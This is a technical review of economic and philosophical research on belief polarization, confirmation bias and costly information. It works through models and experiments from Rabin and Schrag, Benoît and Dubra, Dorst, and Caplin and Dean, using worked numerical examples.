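More evidence doesn't necessarily help someone who misreads it. With clues that are right 75% of the time, an agent who misreads more than a third of contrary clues may become almost certain of the wrong answer and stay that way. If she misreads half of them, she has a 13% chance of ending up like this, however many clues she gets. By contrast, Halpern and Pass's agent, who reads correctly but faces a cost for each clue, rarely goes wrong once that cost is low.

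Good's theorem therefore applies to High but not to the misreader. Rabin and Schrag describe an employer who has to take this into account. She could get an employee to look for investment opportunities at almost no cost, but she may prefer not to, because he would become overconfident and put too much money into risky projects.

Rabin and Schrag knew that costly information could produce something similar. They note in a footnote that if processing information is costly, a natural rule is to stop once one's beliefs are strong enough. They illustrate this with an experiment by Bruner and Potter (1964), who showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who began with a light blur. The severe-blur group may have settled on a poor guess and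 ignored what came later, which Rabin and Schrag accept is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. They modeled misreading instead because they thought experiments like the one on the death penalty had found something stronger.

### The same evidence with two meanings

Benoît and Dubra disagree, and they give an example in which everyone reads everything correctly and at no cost. The question is whether the death penalty deters murder. If it does, it reverses one in ten of the rises in the murder rate that would otherwise have happened. The side question is why some places adopt it. The murder rate would otherwise have risen in 10% of these places if they adopt it for political reasons, and in 80% if they adopt it because murder is getting worse.

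A study of two places that adopted the death penalty finds that murder rose in one and fell in the other. If places adopt it when murder is getting worse, the fall is stronger evidence for deterrence than the rise is against it, and this mixed result is 1.26 times as probable with deterrence as without it. If they adopt it for political reasons, the rise is the stronger evidence, and the result is only 0.91 times as probable with deterrence as without it.

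Ann and Carl are both undecided about deterrence. Ann thinks there is a 17.1% chance that worsening murder rates explain adoption, and Carl puts it at 1.3%. After this study, Ann gives deterrence a probability of 50.1% and Carl gives it 47.9%. A second study of two other places has the same mixed result, and Ann rises to 53.0% while Carl falls to 46.2%. In a population that starts this way, everyone above 48.5% after the first study moves up after the second, and everyone below moves down.

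Even a study that counts against deterrence can move Ann's and Carl's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose the second study had found that murder rose in both places, which is more probable without deterrence whatever the reason for adoption. Carl's belief in deterrence would fall to 47.7%, but Ann's would rise from 50.1% to 50.2%. The two increases in murder would make her 96% sure that adopters are places where murder is getting worse, and if they are, the first study is good evidence for deterrence.

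Benoît and Dubra expect the strongest polarization among people with extreme and opposite opinions, who never polarize in Vaccari's model. Miller and colleagues found more polarization among people with stronger convictions, as did Plous, but Kuhn and Lao found no effect of conviction strength.

The remedies differ as well. Everyone eventually agrees in Benoît and Dubra's model, but free or simpler evidence on deterrence would not quickly bring Ann and Carl together. Benoît and Dubra suggest giving people information about the side question instead. After the two mixed studies, Ann and Carl would both be at 61% if they learned that worsening murder rates explain adoption, and at 45% if they learned that politics explains it.

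Benoît and Dubra apply similar reasoning to an experiment that Rabin and Schrag cite as evidence of misreading. Darley and Gross (1983) told some students that a nine-year-old girl came from a well-off family and others that she came from a poor one, then showed both groups the same video of her answering questions with mixed success. Their ratings of her moved apart. But the groups had been told different things about her, and the same performance might be a good sign in a child from one kind of school and a bad sign in one from another. The ratings moved apart on only four of the eight qualities the students judged, which papers citing the experiment rarely mention.

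Benoît and Dubra say that readers can take their theory as a description of how people reason or only as a benchmark. Taken as a benchmark, it shows that polarization alone doesn't prove that people reason badly, but not that anyone reasons like Ann. Vaccari's model supports the same limited conclusion.

### Doubting the source

An observer may also be wrong about how far the agent believes what he tells her. In Noor and Yang's *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (2026), the agent is told how reliable a source is but isn't sure that this is true. She has a rival theory of how the source works, and she applies Bayes' rule to a weighted average of that theory and what she was told.

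Suppose High's belief in A is 0.78 after the free part, and she then reads the costly part. The experimenter says the costly part is right 80% of the time. She thinks there is an even chance that he is correct, and that otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. She therefore treats it as right 65% of the time. When it favors B, her belief falls to 0.65, rather than to the 0.47 it would reach if she accepted the 80% figure.

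She thinks A is probably true, so a result for B is less likely from a good source than from a coin toss, and her trust in the experimenter's claim also falls, from 50% to 40%. If the costly part had favored A, her trust would have risen to 57%. An observer who takes the claimed 80% for granted will see her trust a source less because it disagrees with her and then underreact to it, but both responses are correct given her doubts.

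Noor and Yang show how a researcher could detect such doubts. For an agent with complete trust, only the ratio of a signal's probabilities under the two states matters, but for a doubtful agent the signal's rarity matters too. Someone may believe a text asking for money if it comes from a sibling who texts all the time, but suspect a scam if the sibling hardly ever texts, even if a genuine request would be equally strong evidence of need in both cases. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026), who kept the ratio the same and found that people updated less on average when the signal was rarer.

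Partial trust doesn't easily explain why the same mixed evidence would push two camps in opposite directions. Noor and Yang prove that it can't if both camps share the same rival theory of how the source goes wrong. Each camp would need its own theory, and someone would have to explain where the two theories came from.

Noor and Yang make these demands deliberately, because researchers can often find some reading of the evidence that makes a set of beliefs Bayesian. They think anyone who explains away a bias should have a plausible story and be ready to test it. A reading cost does well by this standard, because a researcher can vary it and observe the effect.

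### Losing track of what one has ignored

High knows that she hasn't read the costly part, and she doesn't treat the free part as though it were everything. In *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023), the agents filter the evidence and then forget about the filter. They can store only a rough impression, a position on a short scale that moves one step for each piece of evidence they register. Weak evidence mostly adds noise to such a coarse record, so they do better on average by ignoring it, provided that most of the questions they face have strong evidence on both sides.

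Compte's example is the belief among some maternity nurses that more babies arrive at full moon. Suppose a ward expects ten births a day and can cope with twelve, and that the full moon, if it has any effect, raises births by 20%. Thirteen births on a full-moon day are 1.41 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't, and twenty births are 4.42 times as probable. The strongest evidence against the effect is a full-moon day when the ward copes, which is only 1.31 times as probable if there is no effect. A nurse who ignores evidence with a ratio below 1.35 will register only evidence for the effect, whether or not it exists.

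If her scale has two steps on each side of the middle and she triples her odds at each step, she will end up 90% sure of an effect that may not exist. A colleague who uses the same filter but understands it will realize that she would have collected the same evidence whether or not the effect existed, and will keep her prior.

The nurse is right about which way each piece of evidence points. It may be sensible for her to ignore weak evidence to save processing, but that doesn't justify treating the remaining evidence as if she had ignored nothing. She makes this error because she uses one rule for all questions and can't adjust it to each. Compte suggests that she could avoid it by judging evidence in large batches, because a long enough tally of days is strong evidence for whichever answer is true.

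### Handing over the unread evidence

A researcher can test whether a cost explains High's belief by giving her the costly part for nothing. The result depends on what was keeping her at 0.78:

| Why she was at 0.78 | Her belief once she has the costly part | What she says it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading cost too much | 0.47 | It favors B |
| She half trusts the source | 0.65 | It favors B, but may be unreliable |
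| She doesn't trust the source at all | 0.78 | It favors B, but is worthless |
| She misreads contrary evidence | 0.93 | It favors A |

If she reads the free evidence correctly and trusts it, her odds on A fall by a factor of 4, from 3.5 to 0.875. If she misreads it as support for A, they rise by a factor of 4, to 14. Free evidence therefore corrects an agent who had found it too costly to get, but worsens the error of one who misreads it.

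Averages can hide this difference. Rabin and Schrag's agents misread only some of the time, so the beliefs in a group of them would split between 0.47 and 0.93. If they misread half the time, their average belief would fall to 0.70, and a researcher who looked only at the average would record underreaction. He needs to look at individual beliefs. He should also ask people what the evidence showed, because a misreader doesn't know that she has misread a contrary article and will describe it as favorable.

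The researcher also has to make up for the time and effort it takes to read the article and think about it, even if he gives it to her for free. Someone who stays at 0.78 may distrust the source, or she may still have found the article too much trouble. He could give her a reason to take it in by paying her to answer questions about it. She must also believe that he would have given it to her whatever it said. If she suspects that he passes on only findings that contradict her view, she has good reason to discount them.

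A fall to 0.47 would show that she can use the evidence once she has it, but not that she was right to leave it unread, because she may have overestimated the effort of reading it or underestimated its value to her.

### Whether a cost fits the death penalty experiment

The 1979 students had all the evidence in front of them, so they didn't have to look for it and had little choice about reading it. If a cost explains their answers, it must be the cost of thinking about what they had read.

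Part of Lord, Ross and Lepper's own explanation fits this. They suspect, in a passage that Rabin and Schrag quote, that people quickly reduce confirming evidence to a few supportive impressions but keep thinking about disconfirming evidence, looking for less damaging interpretations. High similarly stops reading after agreement and reads on after contradiction.

When checking evidence takes effort, two Bayesians can move further apart after reading the same studies. Suppose a study is equally likely to be sound, and right 80% of the time, or flawed, and no better than a coin toss. Finding out which takes effort. A supporter of the death penalty with a prior of 0.7 for deterrence starts with the study against it. If a correct guess about deterrence is worth 1, checking this study is worth 0.11 to her, because she would change her guess if it proved sound. She checks it, finds that it is flawed,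 and stays at 0.70. She then reads the favorable study. Checking it couldn't change her guess, so she leaves it unchecked, allows for the chance that it is flawed, and rises to 0.81. By the same reasoning, an opponent with a prior of 0.3 who starts with the study against his view falls to 0.19. If both studies are flawed, an observer who knows this will think that neither person should have moved.

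But this story fits the actual experiment badly. The students had no guess to make and won nothing for being right, so a student who cared only about such rewards would not have thought hard about either study. The students must have wanted to be right for its own sake, or wanted something else, such as to defend their views. The experimenters also gave them the criticisms of both studies and made them write about each, so it is hard to see how they could have missed the flaws in the study that supported their views through lack of effort.

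The cost of thinking has the most trouble explaining why some supporters reported moving *toward* the death penalty after reading the details of the study against deterrence, since even a worthless study is no evidence for their side. A supporter might have thought of new arguments for her side while reading, but to be rational she would have had to allow for having looked only on that side, which Compte's nurse fails to do. Lord, Ross and Lepper suggest that people may even come to treat flaws in the opposing evidence as a sign that their own view is correct, which is an unsound inference however costly thinking is.

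Benoît and Dubra's explanation doesn't require information to be costly. They argue that the two studies together amount to a finding that murder falls in about half the places that adopt the death penalty, much as research at the time found. Someone who thinks places adopt it because their murder rates are worsening will see this as support for deterrence, and is also likely to have favored deterrence already. Benoît and Dubra offer this as one possible reason and don't claim to know what the students thought about adoption. Their case is stronger for the nuclear experiment, because Plous asked people whether the breakdown or the safeguards mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards came to think deterrence safer, and those who chose the breakdown came to think it less safe.

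The students' lopsided ratings may also reveal less about their beliefs than they seem to. Benoît and Dubra point to an experiment by Kunda (1987), who gave people an article linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. When Kunda described the disease as serious, women who drank a lot of coffee rated the article as less convincing than other readers did. When Kunda described the disease as harmless, they rated the article about the same as women who drank little coffee. But in both cases the heavy coffee drinkers put their own chance of getting the disease about 30% higher than the light coffee drinkers did. So they seem to have believed the article equally in both cases, even though they rated it as less convincing when the disease was serious.

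## Patterns that optimal information choice rules out

A cost of information cannot explain every pattern of belief and behavior, even if a researcher may assume any cost he likes. Some patterns are impossible for an agent who reads correctly and weighs the value of reading against its cost, so those patterns need another explanation.

### What an agent can expect of her own beliefs

High, who has a prior of 0.7 for A, stops reading when the free part of the evidence favors A and reads on when it favors B. By her own estimate, this rule won't make her surer of A on average, although it looks as if it should. There is a 54% chance that the free part favors A and she stops at 0.78. There is a 26% chance that the free part favors B and the costly part favors A, which raises her belief to 0.86, and a 20% chance that both parts favor B, which lowers it to 0.28. Weighted by their chances, these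 beliefs average 0.70, the same as her prior.

The same is true of any rule for choosing evidence. Let *s* stand for everything she might end up having read. Then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(A\mid s)=\sum_s P(A\text{ and }s)=P(A)$$

An agent's rule for gathering evidence determines which bodies of evidence she might end up with and how probable each one is. If she updates by Bayes' rule, the probability-weighted average of her possible posteriors always equals her prior, so she can't plan a course of reading that she expects to raise her credence in her view.

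She can still expect to become surer more often than not. High thinks she has an 80% chance of ending above 0.70. The possible rises are small (0.08 or 0.16) and the one possible fall is large (0.42), so they balance. An agent with a prior of *p* has, by her own estimate, at most a *p*/*q* chance of ending at *q* or higher, because otherwise her average final belief would exceed *p*. Someone who starts undecided therefore thinks she has at most a 56% chance of ever being 90% sure of A.

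High also expects Low's belief in A to move toward hers, from a prior of 0.30 to an average of 0.39. She thinks A is probably true, so the evidence will probably favor it. Low expects the same of High in reverse. They polarize 44% of the time, but neither expects their beliefs to move apart on average.

### Average belief in the truth

An observer who knows which state is true can make a stronger prediction. If A is true, High's final belief in A averages 0.765, and if B is true, it averages 0.549. Either way, she moves toward the truth on average. Reading less slows this movement but doesn't reverse it:

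| What High reads | Average belief in A if A is true | Average belief in A if B is true | Average by her own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Only the free part | 0.710 | 0.676 | 0.700 |
| The costly part when it is worth 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.549 | 0.700 |
| Everything | 0.802 | 0.462 | 0.700 |

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give a short proof that this always happens. Let *Q* be the agent's posterior for A and *p* her prior. By Bayes' rule, evidence that takes her to a posterior of *Q* is *Q*/*p* times as probable when A is true as it is by her own estimate. So if A is true, evidence that raises her belief is more common than she expected, and evidence that lowers it is rarer. Her average posterior when A is true is therefore

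$$E[Q\mid A]=\frac{E[Q^2]}{p}=p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{p}\;\ge\;p$$

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if the evidence can't change her belief. For High, the variance is 0.045, and 0.7 + 0.045/0.7 is about 0.765.

Francetich and Kreps had already published the average result in 2014, under the title "Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... on Average", but none of the colleagues Hart and Rinott asked knew of it. A companion paper on sequences of observations, also called *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), adds that each further observation raises the average.

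The proof requires the agent to know how probable each piece of evidence is in each state, but her prior can be inaccurate. The result also holds if she underrates an honest source, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough. It can fail if she overrates a source. If High believed that a 60% accurate signal was 95% accurate, her average belief in A when A is true would fall from 0.70 to 0.63.

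Misreading can also lead an agent away from the truth. Suppose Rabin and Schrag's agent starts with a belief of 0.7 in A, sees one clue that is right 75% of the time, and misreads half of all contrary clues as support. If B is true, she reads the clue as favoring A 62.5% of the time, and her belief in A rises to 0.875. The rest of the time it falls to 0.44. Her belief in A averages 0.71, slightly further from the truth than where she started. An agent who correctly interprets what she reads cannot move away from the truth on average, however costly reading is.

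This has two limitations as a test. First, the average runs over all the evidence that people might have seen, and an experimenter who shows everyone the same two studies has sampled it only once. If those studies happen to mislead, good Bayesians will all move away from the truth together. Second, the experimenter has to know the truth, and nobody knew it in the death penalty experiment. The test therefore suits laboratory questions whose answers the experimenter sets, with evidence drawn separately for each person.

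The theorem is also limited to the exact truth and need not hold for a broader claim that includes it. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, which we can take to be that the death penalty deters strongly, weakly or not at all. Suppose a study favors deterrence with probability 3/4, 1/2 or 3/8 in these states, respectively. If the truth is that the death penalty deters weakly, a reader's probability for "weakly" rises on average from 0.333 to 0.336, but her probability that it deters at all falls from 0.667 to 0.657. The theorem is therefore consistent with the result of Novák and colleagues, whose inattentive agents can move away from the truth on average.

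### Foreseeing one's own polarization

Reflection is philosophers' name for the rule that an agent's expected posterior equals her prior. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people routinely break it. One case is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for his graduate work. Cohen had not yet made up his mind about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by virtue of meaning from those that depend on facts. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard didn't, so he could predict his future opinion from his choice of university, even though that choice was no evidence about the distinction.

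Dorst also gives political examples. Dorst went to a liberal university in a city, while an old friend, Dan, took a job tending bar in a rural town. Neither had a strong view on whether guns increase safety, but both could have predicted that Dan would come to believe they do and Dorst would come to doubt it.

Other models of rational polarization don't cover such cases, because in those models only someone who knows more than the agents can predict the polarization. Nimark and Sundaresan's agents end up clustered at opposite extremes, and an observer who knows the truth can predict how many will end at each. But an agent who starts undecided expects to end at 0.5 on average. Benoît and Dubra's agents are Bayesian in the same way. If Dorst is right about the examples, neither costly information nor differences in background beliefs can explain them, so either people like Cohen reason badly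 or the standard Bayesian model is too narrow.

Dorst defends the second possibility. He keeps the requirement behind Good's theorem, that an agent should expect her later self to decide at least as well as she would now, whatever the decision. He drops the assumption that a rational agent can always tell what she ought to believe. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. He proves that without ambiguity, an update satisfies Good's requirement if and only if it obeys Reflection, but that with ambiguity, an update can satisfy the requirement and still violate Reflection.

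In the main example, a word puzzle, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin flip determined whether she got a solvable string, so she starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is solvable. If it is, she finds the word half the time.

On the standard account, she learns only whether she found a word. A quarter of the time she finds one and becomes certain that one exists. Otherwise her belief falls to 1/3. Her average belief afterward is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5, as Reflection requires.

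Dorst argues that the solver has more evidence, because solvable strings tend to look like words, though she can't always tell whether this one does. In the model, her confidence that there is a word should fall to 1/3 when there is none, but the hints make it rational for it to rise to 2/3 when there is a word she has missed. She can't tell for certain which response is right. Her average confidence is now 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1, or about 0.58. The rational belief is never less accurate than on the standard account, and is sometimes more accurate. It still drifts upward on average, because only finding a word gives her clear evidence.

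Suppose Thomas faces puzzles that are solvable when the coin lands tails. His belief in heads should drift downward while Haley's drifts upward. Dorst proves that people can predictably end up with very different beliefs after a long series of such updates, in which each person expects every update to make their beliefs about its subject more accurate.

The different kinds of agent leave different traces in their average beliefs:

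| Agent | Starting belief | Average over all cases | Average if the claim is true | Average if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, who stops reading early | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Rabin and Schrag's misreader | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Haley on the standard account | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Haley on Dorst's account | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Dorst's Haley drifts, as the misreader does, but she moves toward the truth whether or not there is a word.

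A standard Bayesian will object that if Haley responds differently to the two kinds of unsolved string, she must be detecting a difference and should update on what she detects. If she could tell the two apart completely, she would become certain in each case and her average would return to 0.5. Dorst replies that the objector assumes anyone who can distinguish two situations at all can do so with certainty. They disagree about whether a person can respond correctly to a hint without being able to tell that she has. People with a tip-of-the-tongue feeling probably do something like this, but it is less clear that their feelings match the truth as well as they do in the model.

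A simpler explanation for an upward drift is that people give too little weight to their failure to find a word. Someone whose confidence fell only to 0.44 after every failure would also average 0.58. But she would be equally confident about missed words and unsolvable strings, whereas Dorst's Haley should be more confident about missed words. Dorst reports a word-search experiment that supports the polarizing effect, and comparing people's confidence in these two groups of unsolved strings would help show whether the effect is rational.

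Dorst extends the idea to confirmation bias. Looking for a flaw in an argument resembles looking for a word, because finding one is clear evidence and finding none is not. People who search harder for flaws in opposing arguments, as Edwards and Smith's participants seemed to do, will therefore drift toward their own side. Neither this nor the cost of thinking explains why some supporters of the death penalty reported supporting it more strongly after reading a study against it.

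Dorst also notes that biased processing often disappears when evidence is easier to interpret. That fits the ambiguity account, but it fits an account based on the effort of reading equally well, because simpler evidence takes less effort to read.

### Choices that no information cost can explain

Beliefs are hard to measure, so economists prefer to test the cost explanation with choices. Ordinary choices aren't enough. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that someone who takes an orange when there is also an apple may prefer oranges or may not have noticed the apple. The remedy is to record how often a person chooses each option in each state of the world. An experimenter who sets the state can do this, and psychologists have done it since the 1830s, when Ernst Weber put a heavier weight in one of a person's hands and asked which hand held it.

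Let *P(a,ω)* be how often state *ω* occurs and the agent chooses option *a*, and let *u(a,ω)* be what that option pays in that state. Caplin and Martin proved in 2015 that her choices fit a Bayesian with some private information if and only if, for every option *a* that she chooses and every alternative *b*,

$$\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(b,\omega)$$

Under the condition called "no improving action switches", or NIAS, an agent wouldn't gain by switching to *b* on every occasion when she chose *a*.

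The condition doesn't mention information costs because the agent has already incurred them by the time she chooses. However large they were, she should make the best use of the information she has.

Caplin and Dean, also in 2015, added a condition on how she chooses her information. Let *Vⱼ(k)* be the most she could earn in problem *j*, before costs, with the information that she used in problem *k*. For any cycle of problems 1, 2, …, *J*, with problem *J* + 1 standing for problem 1 again,

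$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}V_j(j)\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}V_j(j+1)$$

The "no improving attention cycles" condition (NIAC) rules out cases where a person could raise her total earnings by moving her information around among the problems. Moving it would leave her total cost unchanged, so if it would raise her earnings, she can't have chosen well. Suppose she is right 85% of the time when a correct guess pays $1 and 75% of the time when it pays $10. She earns $8.35 on average from one problem of each kind, but would earn $9.25 if she swapped her effort between them. In simple guessing problems, NIAC means that accuracy can't fall as the prize rises.

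Caplin and Dean proved that choices fit some cost of information if and only if they satisfy both conditions. High satisfies NIAS because she always guesses the state she has good reason to think more probable. Her confirmatory pattern of beliefs violates neither condition.

The following agent does break one. Her prior for A is 0.9, she looks at a signal that is right 80% of the time, and she guesses whatever it favors. These are the frequencies of each combination:

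| | A is true | B is true |
|---|---|---|
| She guesses A | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| She guesses B | 0.18 | 0.08 |

When she guesses B, A is true 69% of the time (0.18 ÷ 0.26). If she switched all those guesses to A, she would be right 90% of the time overall instead of 80%. Her behavior isn't optimal at any signal cost, because a higher cost makes it even worse to buy the signal and then use it badly. Psychologists call this pattern base-rate neglect.

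A defender of the cost explanation can reply that the base rate is also information, which the agent may not have taken in. Suppose an experimenter sets the base rate for A at 0.9 in half the problems and 0.1 in the other half, and states it in the instructions. An agent who skips that line should treat A and B as equally likely and follow the signal. Over all the problems, her guesses of B are right 80% of the time, so she satisfies NIAS. A researcher will see a violation only by looking separately at the problems with a base rate of 0.9.

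Caplin makes a similar point about games. A player who nearly always meets one game may play its best move out of habit, and she will look foolish to an observer who knows that the current game is different. Some misperception of the game can explain almost any play in a single game, so a researcher has to look at choices across all the games the player might have been facing.

However, an agent who read the base rate could guess the likelier state every time and be right 90% of the time without looking at the signal. Ignoring the base rate makes sense only if reading that one number costs her more than a tenth of the prize, which is more than a dollar when the prize is $10. An experimenter can test this by raising the prize or asking her to type the base rate before she guesses. If she can repeat the number and still follows the signal, the cost of reading it doesn't explain her choice.

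She may still find it hard to work out what the two numbers imply together. Caplin thinks it plausible that Bayesian reasoning takes effort, and leaves open which biases appear when people put in less. A model in which reasoning takes effort would have to drop the assumption behind NIAS, that people use whatever information they have correctly and without effort.

A person can also break the conditions because she cares about her beliefs for their own sake. Caplin mentions people who may reject worrying information about a disease such as Huntington's. Their choices make sense if they dread bad news, but not if they value information only as a guide to action.

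### Whether attention responds to stakes

Sims's original theory gave the agent a fixed capacity for information. Under that theory she can direct her attention differently as the stakes change, but she can't increase it. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, worked out what this implies for choices. Information that she used in any problem must have been available to her in all of them, so she can never gain in one problem by borrowing the information she used in another:

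$$V_i(i)\;\ge\;V_i(j)\quad\text{for all problems } i \text{ and } j$$

This is stricter than NIAS and NIAC together. In a guessing task with a prize for being right, it requires accuracy to be the same at every prize. When information is costly, accuracy may also rise with the prize.

Caplin and colleagues applied the test to data from earlier experiments, in which the prize was a chance of winning money. In one, by Dewan and Neligh, 81 people judged whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots. They were about 24 percentage points more accurate when the reward was in the top quarter than when it was in the bottom quarter. In another, people saw 24 polygons and judged whether more had seven sides or nine. They were right 63% of the time for the smallest reward and 68% for the largest. Caplin and colleagues rejected a fixed capacity in both cases, and also in a task from Dean and Neligh's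 experiments in which people judged which of two colors was more common.

The polygon data don't quite fit a cost of information either. Accuracy was 69% at the second-highest reward and 68% at the highest. This strictly violates NIAC, but a drop that small could easily be chance.

When Dewan and Neligh's participants judged the size of an angle, by contrast, their accuracy hardly changed with the reward, and Caplin and colleagues couldn't reject a fixed capacity. They suggest that more effort helps when people can check their answer, as they can by counting dots again, but that looking longer at an angle doesn't help much. People also barely improved on a task about correct and incorrect equations, but they were already right 83% of the time for a tiny reward.

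When higher pay doesn't reduce an apparent bias in an experiment, the participants may be misreading the evidence, or they may have reached a limit that more effort can't overcome. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether higher pay improves participants' accuracy on similar questions where they have no prior view to defend.

### What choices cannot settle

Passing Caplin and Dean's conditions shows only that some cost of information fits a person's choices, and usually a wide range of costs does. In the color task, people were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned a 5% chance of the prize, and 71% of the time when it earned a 40% chance. The extra accuracy would have raised their chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points at the lower reward, where they didn't put in the extra attention, and it raised it by 1.6 points at the higher reward, where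 they did. So the extra attention cost them the equivalent of 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and any cost function that puts it in that range explains these choices equally well.

Narrowing the range takes stronger assumptions. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang 2026) shows that a researcher can recover the cost of attention from choices without knowing how people's tastes vary. But the method assumes that the cost takes the entropy form, and it requires one outside factor that changes payoffs and another that changes the cost of information.

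Wang applies the method to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short paid tasks. The two factors are the wage and the clarity of the job description. Wang estimates that workers take an average task 2.6% of the time and would take it 12.9% of the time if they knew everything about it. Assuming a different form for the cost of information would probably change these estimates, and the workers' choices alone can't show which form is right.

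Choices alone can also fail to distinguish costly attention from bias. The misreader who starts with a belief of 0.7 in A and sees one clue will guess A when her belief rises to 0.875 and B when it falls to 0.44. When she guesses B, B is true 56% of the time, so she satisfies NIAS. Her guesses match those of an agent who correctly reads a less informative signal. Only her stated confidence reveals the bias, because she is 87.5% sure of A when she guesses it, but those guesses are right 77% of the time.

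Ilinov (2023), in *Essays on Endogenous Information Acquisition in Economics*, proves with Ole Jann that choices can't even show whether people lack information. They compare rational inattention with a "conformity game", in which everyone knows exactly what is best for them but pays a penalty for departing from the average choice. If a person of type *j* chooses option *i* with probability *pᵢʲ*, and the average person chooses it with probability *p̄ᵢ*, the penalty is

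$$\sum_i p_i^j\,\ln\frac{p_i^j}{\bar p_i}$$

Suppose 70% of people are better off with option A and 30% with option B. The right option pays 1, the wrong one pays nothing, and the penalty is 0.5. Then 4% of those better off with A choose B, and 30% of those better off with B choose A. The inattentive agent with a prior of 0.7 on A and an information cost of 0.5 per unit has the same error rates. She leans toward the likelier option because she hasn't looked closely enough, whereas the conformists lean toward the popular one despite knowing which is better for them.

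By Bayes' rule, *pᵢʲ* divided by *p̄ᵢ* equals the probability of state *j* given that the agent chose *i*, divided by the prior probability of *j*. The total penalty in the conformity game therefore equals the inattentive agent's information cost, and a planner seeking the best total outcome for the conformists would solve exactly the agent's problem.

The conformists reach that outcome on their own, even though each ignores how her choice affects the average. Ignoring this effect doesn't matter because the average choice is already the reference point that minimizes the total penalty, so shifting it slightly doesn't change the total. Ilinov and Jann show that, with three or more options, no other penalty of the same general form has this property.

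The equivalence matters for political beliefs, where people may have social reasons to go along with their own side. A researcher who sees some voters choose against their interests can't tell from their votes whether they didn't read the platform or read it and didn't want to stand out. Letting people choose in private would remove penalties from others without changing the effort of reading the platform, but it might not remove people's own desire to conform.

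The equivalence also depends on each inattentive person having her own source of information. If many of them rely on the same newspaper, they will make the same mistakes together, and the share of people who choose wrongly will swing from one occasion to the next. In the conformity game that share stays at about 12%, so a researcher who watches the same group decide many similar questions has some chance of telling inattention from conformity.

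## What experiments find when people choose their information

Caplin and Dean's conditions identify the choices that some cost of information could explain. Experimenters have since tested whether people make such choices, and the results depend on the task. In tasks where people decide how hard to look at something, they look harder when more is at stake, though often not by the right amount. Higher stakes barely help people who already have the evidence and only need to work out what it implies.

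### Looking harder when it pays

Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018) reports four experiments in which effort was the only cost of information. The published version (2023) has the same main conclusions. Participants saw 100 balls on a screen, some red and some blue, and chose an option whose payoff depended on how many were red. They had no time limit and paid no fee, so anyone who wanted to be right could count the balls, and a few did. Everyone had to stay in the laboratory until all participants had finished, so hurrying didn't let them leave early.

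In the color task, whose results Caplin and colleagues used as evidence against a fixed capacity, 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, and each person faced each reward 50 times. They were right 67% of the time at the lowest reward and 75% at the highest. When each person's choices were tested separately, 81% of people showed no statistically significant violation of Caplin and Dean's conditions. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the conditions are easy to meet in a task this simple.

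People differed a great deal. Some guessed almost at random whatever the reward, some were nearly always right even for a 5% chance of winning, and others worked harder as the reward rose. An observer who assumed that everyone faced the same information cost would misjudge many of them.

A simpler explanation is that everyone gets information of fixed quality and chooses as well as they can from it. Dean and Neligh tested this by adding an option, as Matějka and McKay had proposed. They first gave 28 people a choice between a sure 50 points, each worth a 1% chance of $20, and a bet that paid slightly more than 50 points if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. They then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. When 51 balls were red, people took the bet 28% of the time without the third option and 56% of the time with it. When 49 were red,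 they rarely took the bet in either case.

If people's information were fixed, adding an option could not make them choose the bet more often. The increase matches Matějka and McKay's example, in which a new option made attention worthwhile.

Another experiment comes closest to the question of apparent bias, because it varied people's priors. Dean and Neligh told 54 people how likely each of two states was (47 or 53 red balls) and paid $10 for a correct guess. These are the group's results:

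| Stated probability of the likelier state | Wrong when the likelier state is true | Wrong when the other state is true | Right overall | Right if they had always guessed the likelier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 23% | 29% | 74% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 12% | 38% | 78% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 40% | 83% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 9% | 51% | 85% | 85% |

As the prior became stronger, people missed more of the evidence against it and less of the evidence for it. An outside observer who had counted the balls might call this confirmation bias. But leaning toward the likelier state made people more accurate overall, and rational inattention predicts errors of this shape. (A Bayesian with a fixed blurry picture would also lean toward her prior, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people chose how closely to look.)

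People were worse at knowing when to stop looking. Under an entropy cost, a person should stop looking and always guess the likelier state if its stated probability is higher than the share of guesses they get right at even odds. Only about 30% of the people in this position did so. At a prior of 0.85, the group did no better than if nobody had looked at the screen. Confident people did show the complacency that Nimark and Sundaresan predict, but much less than an entropy cost implies.

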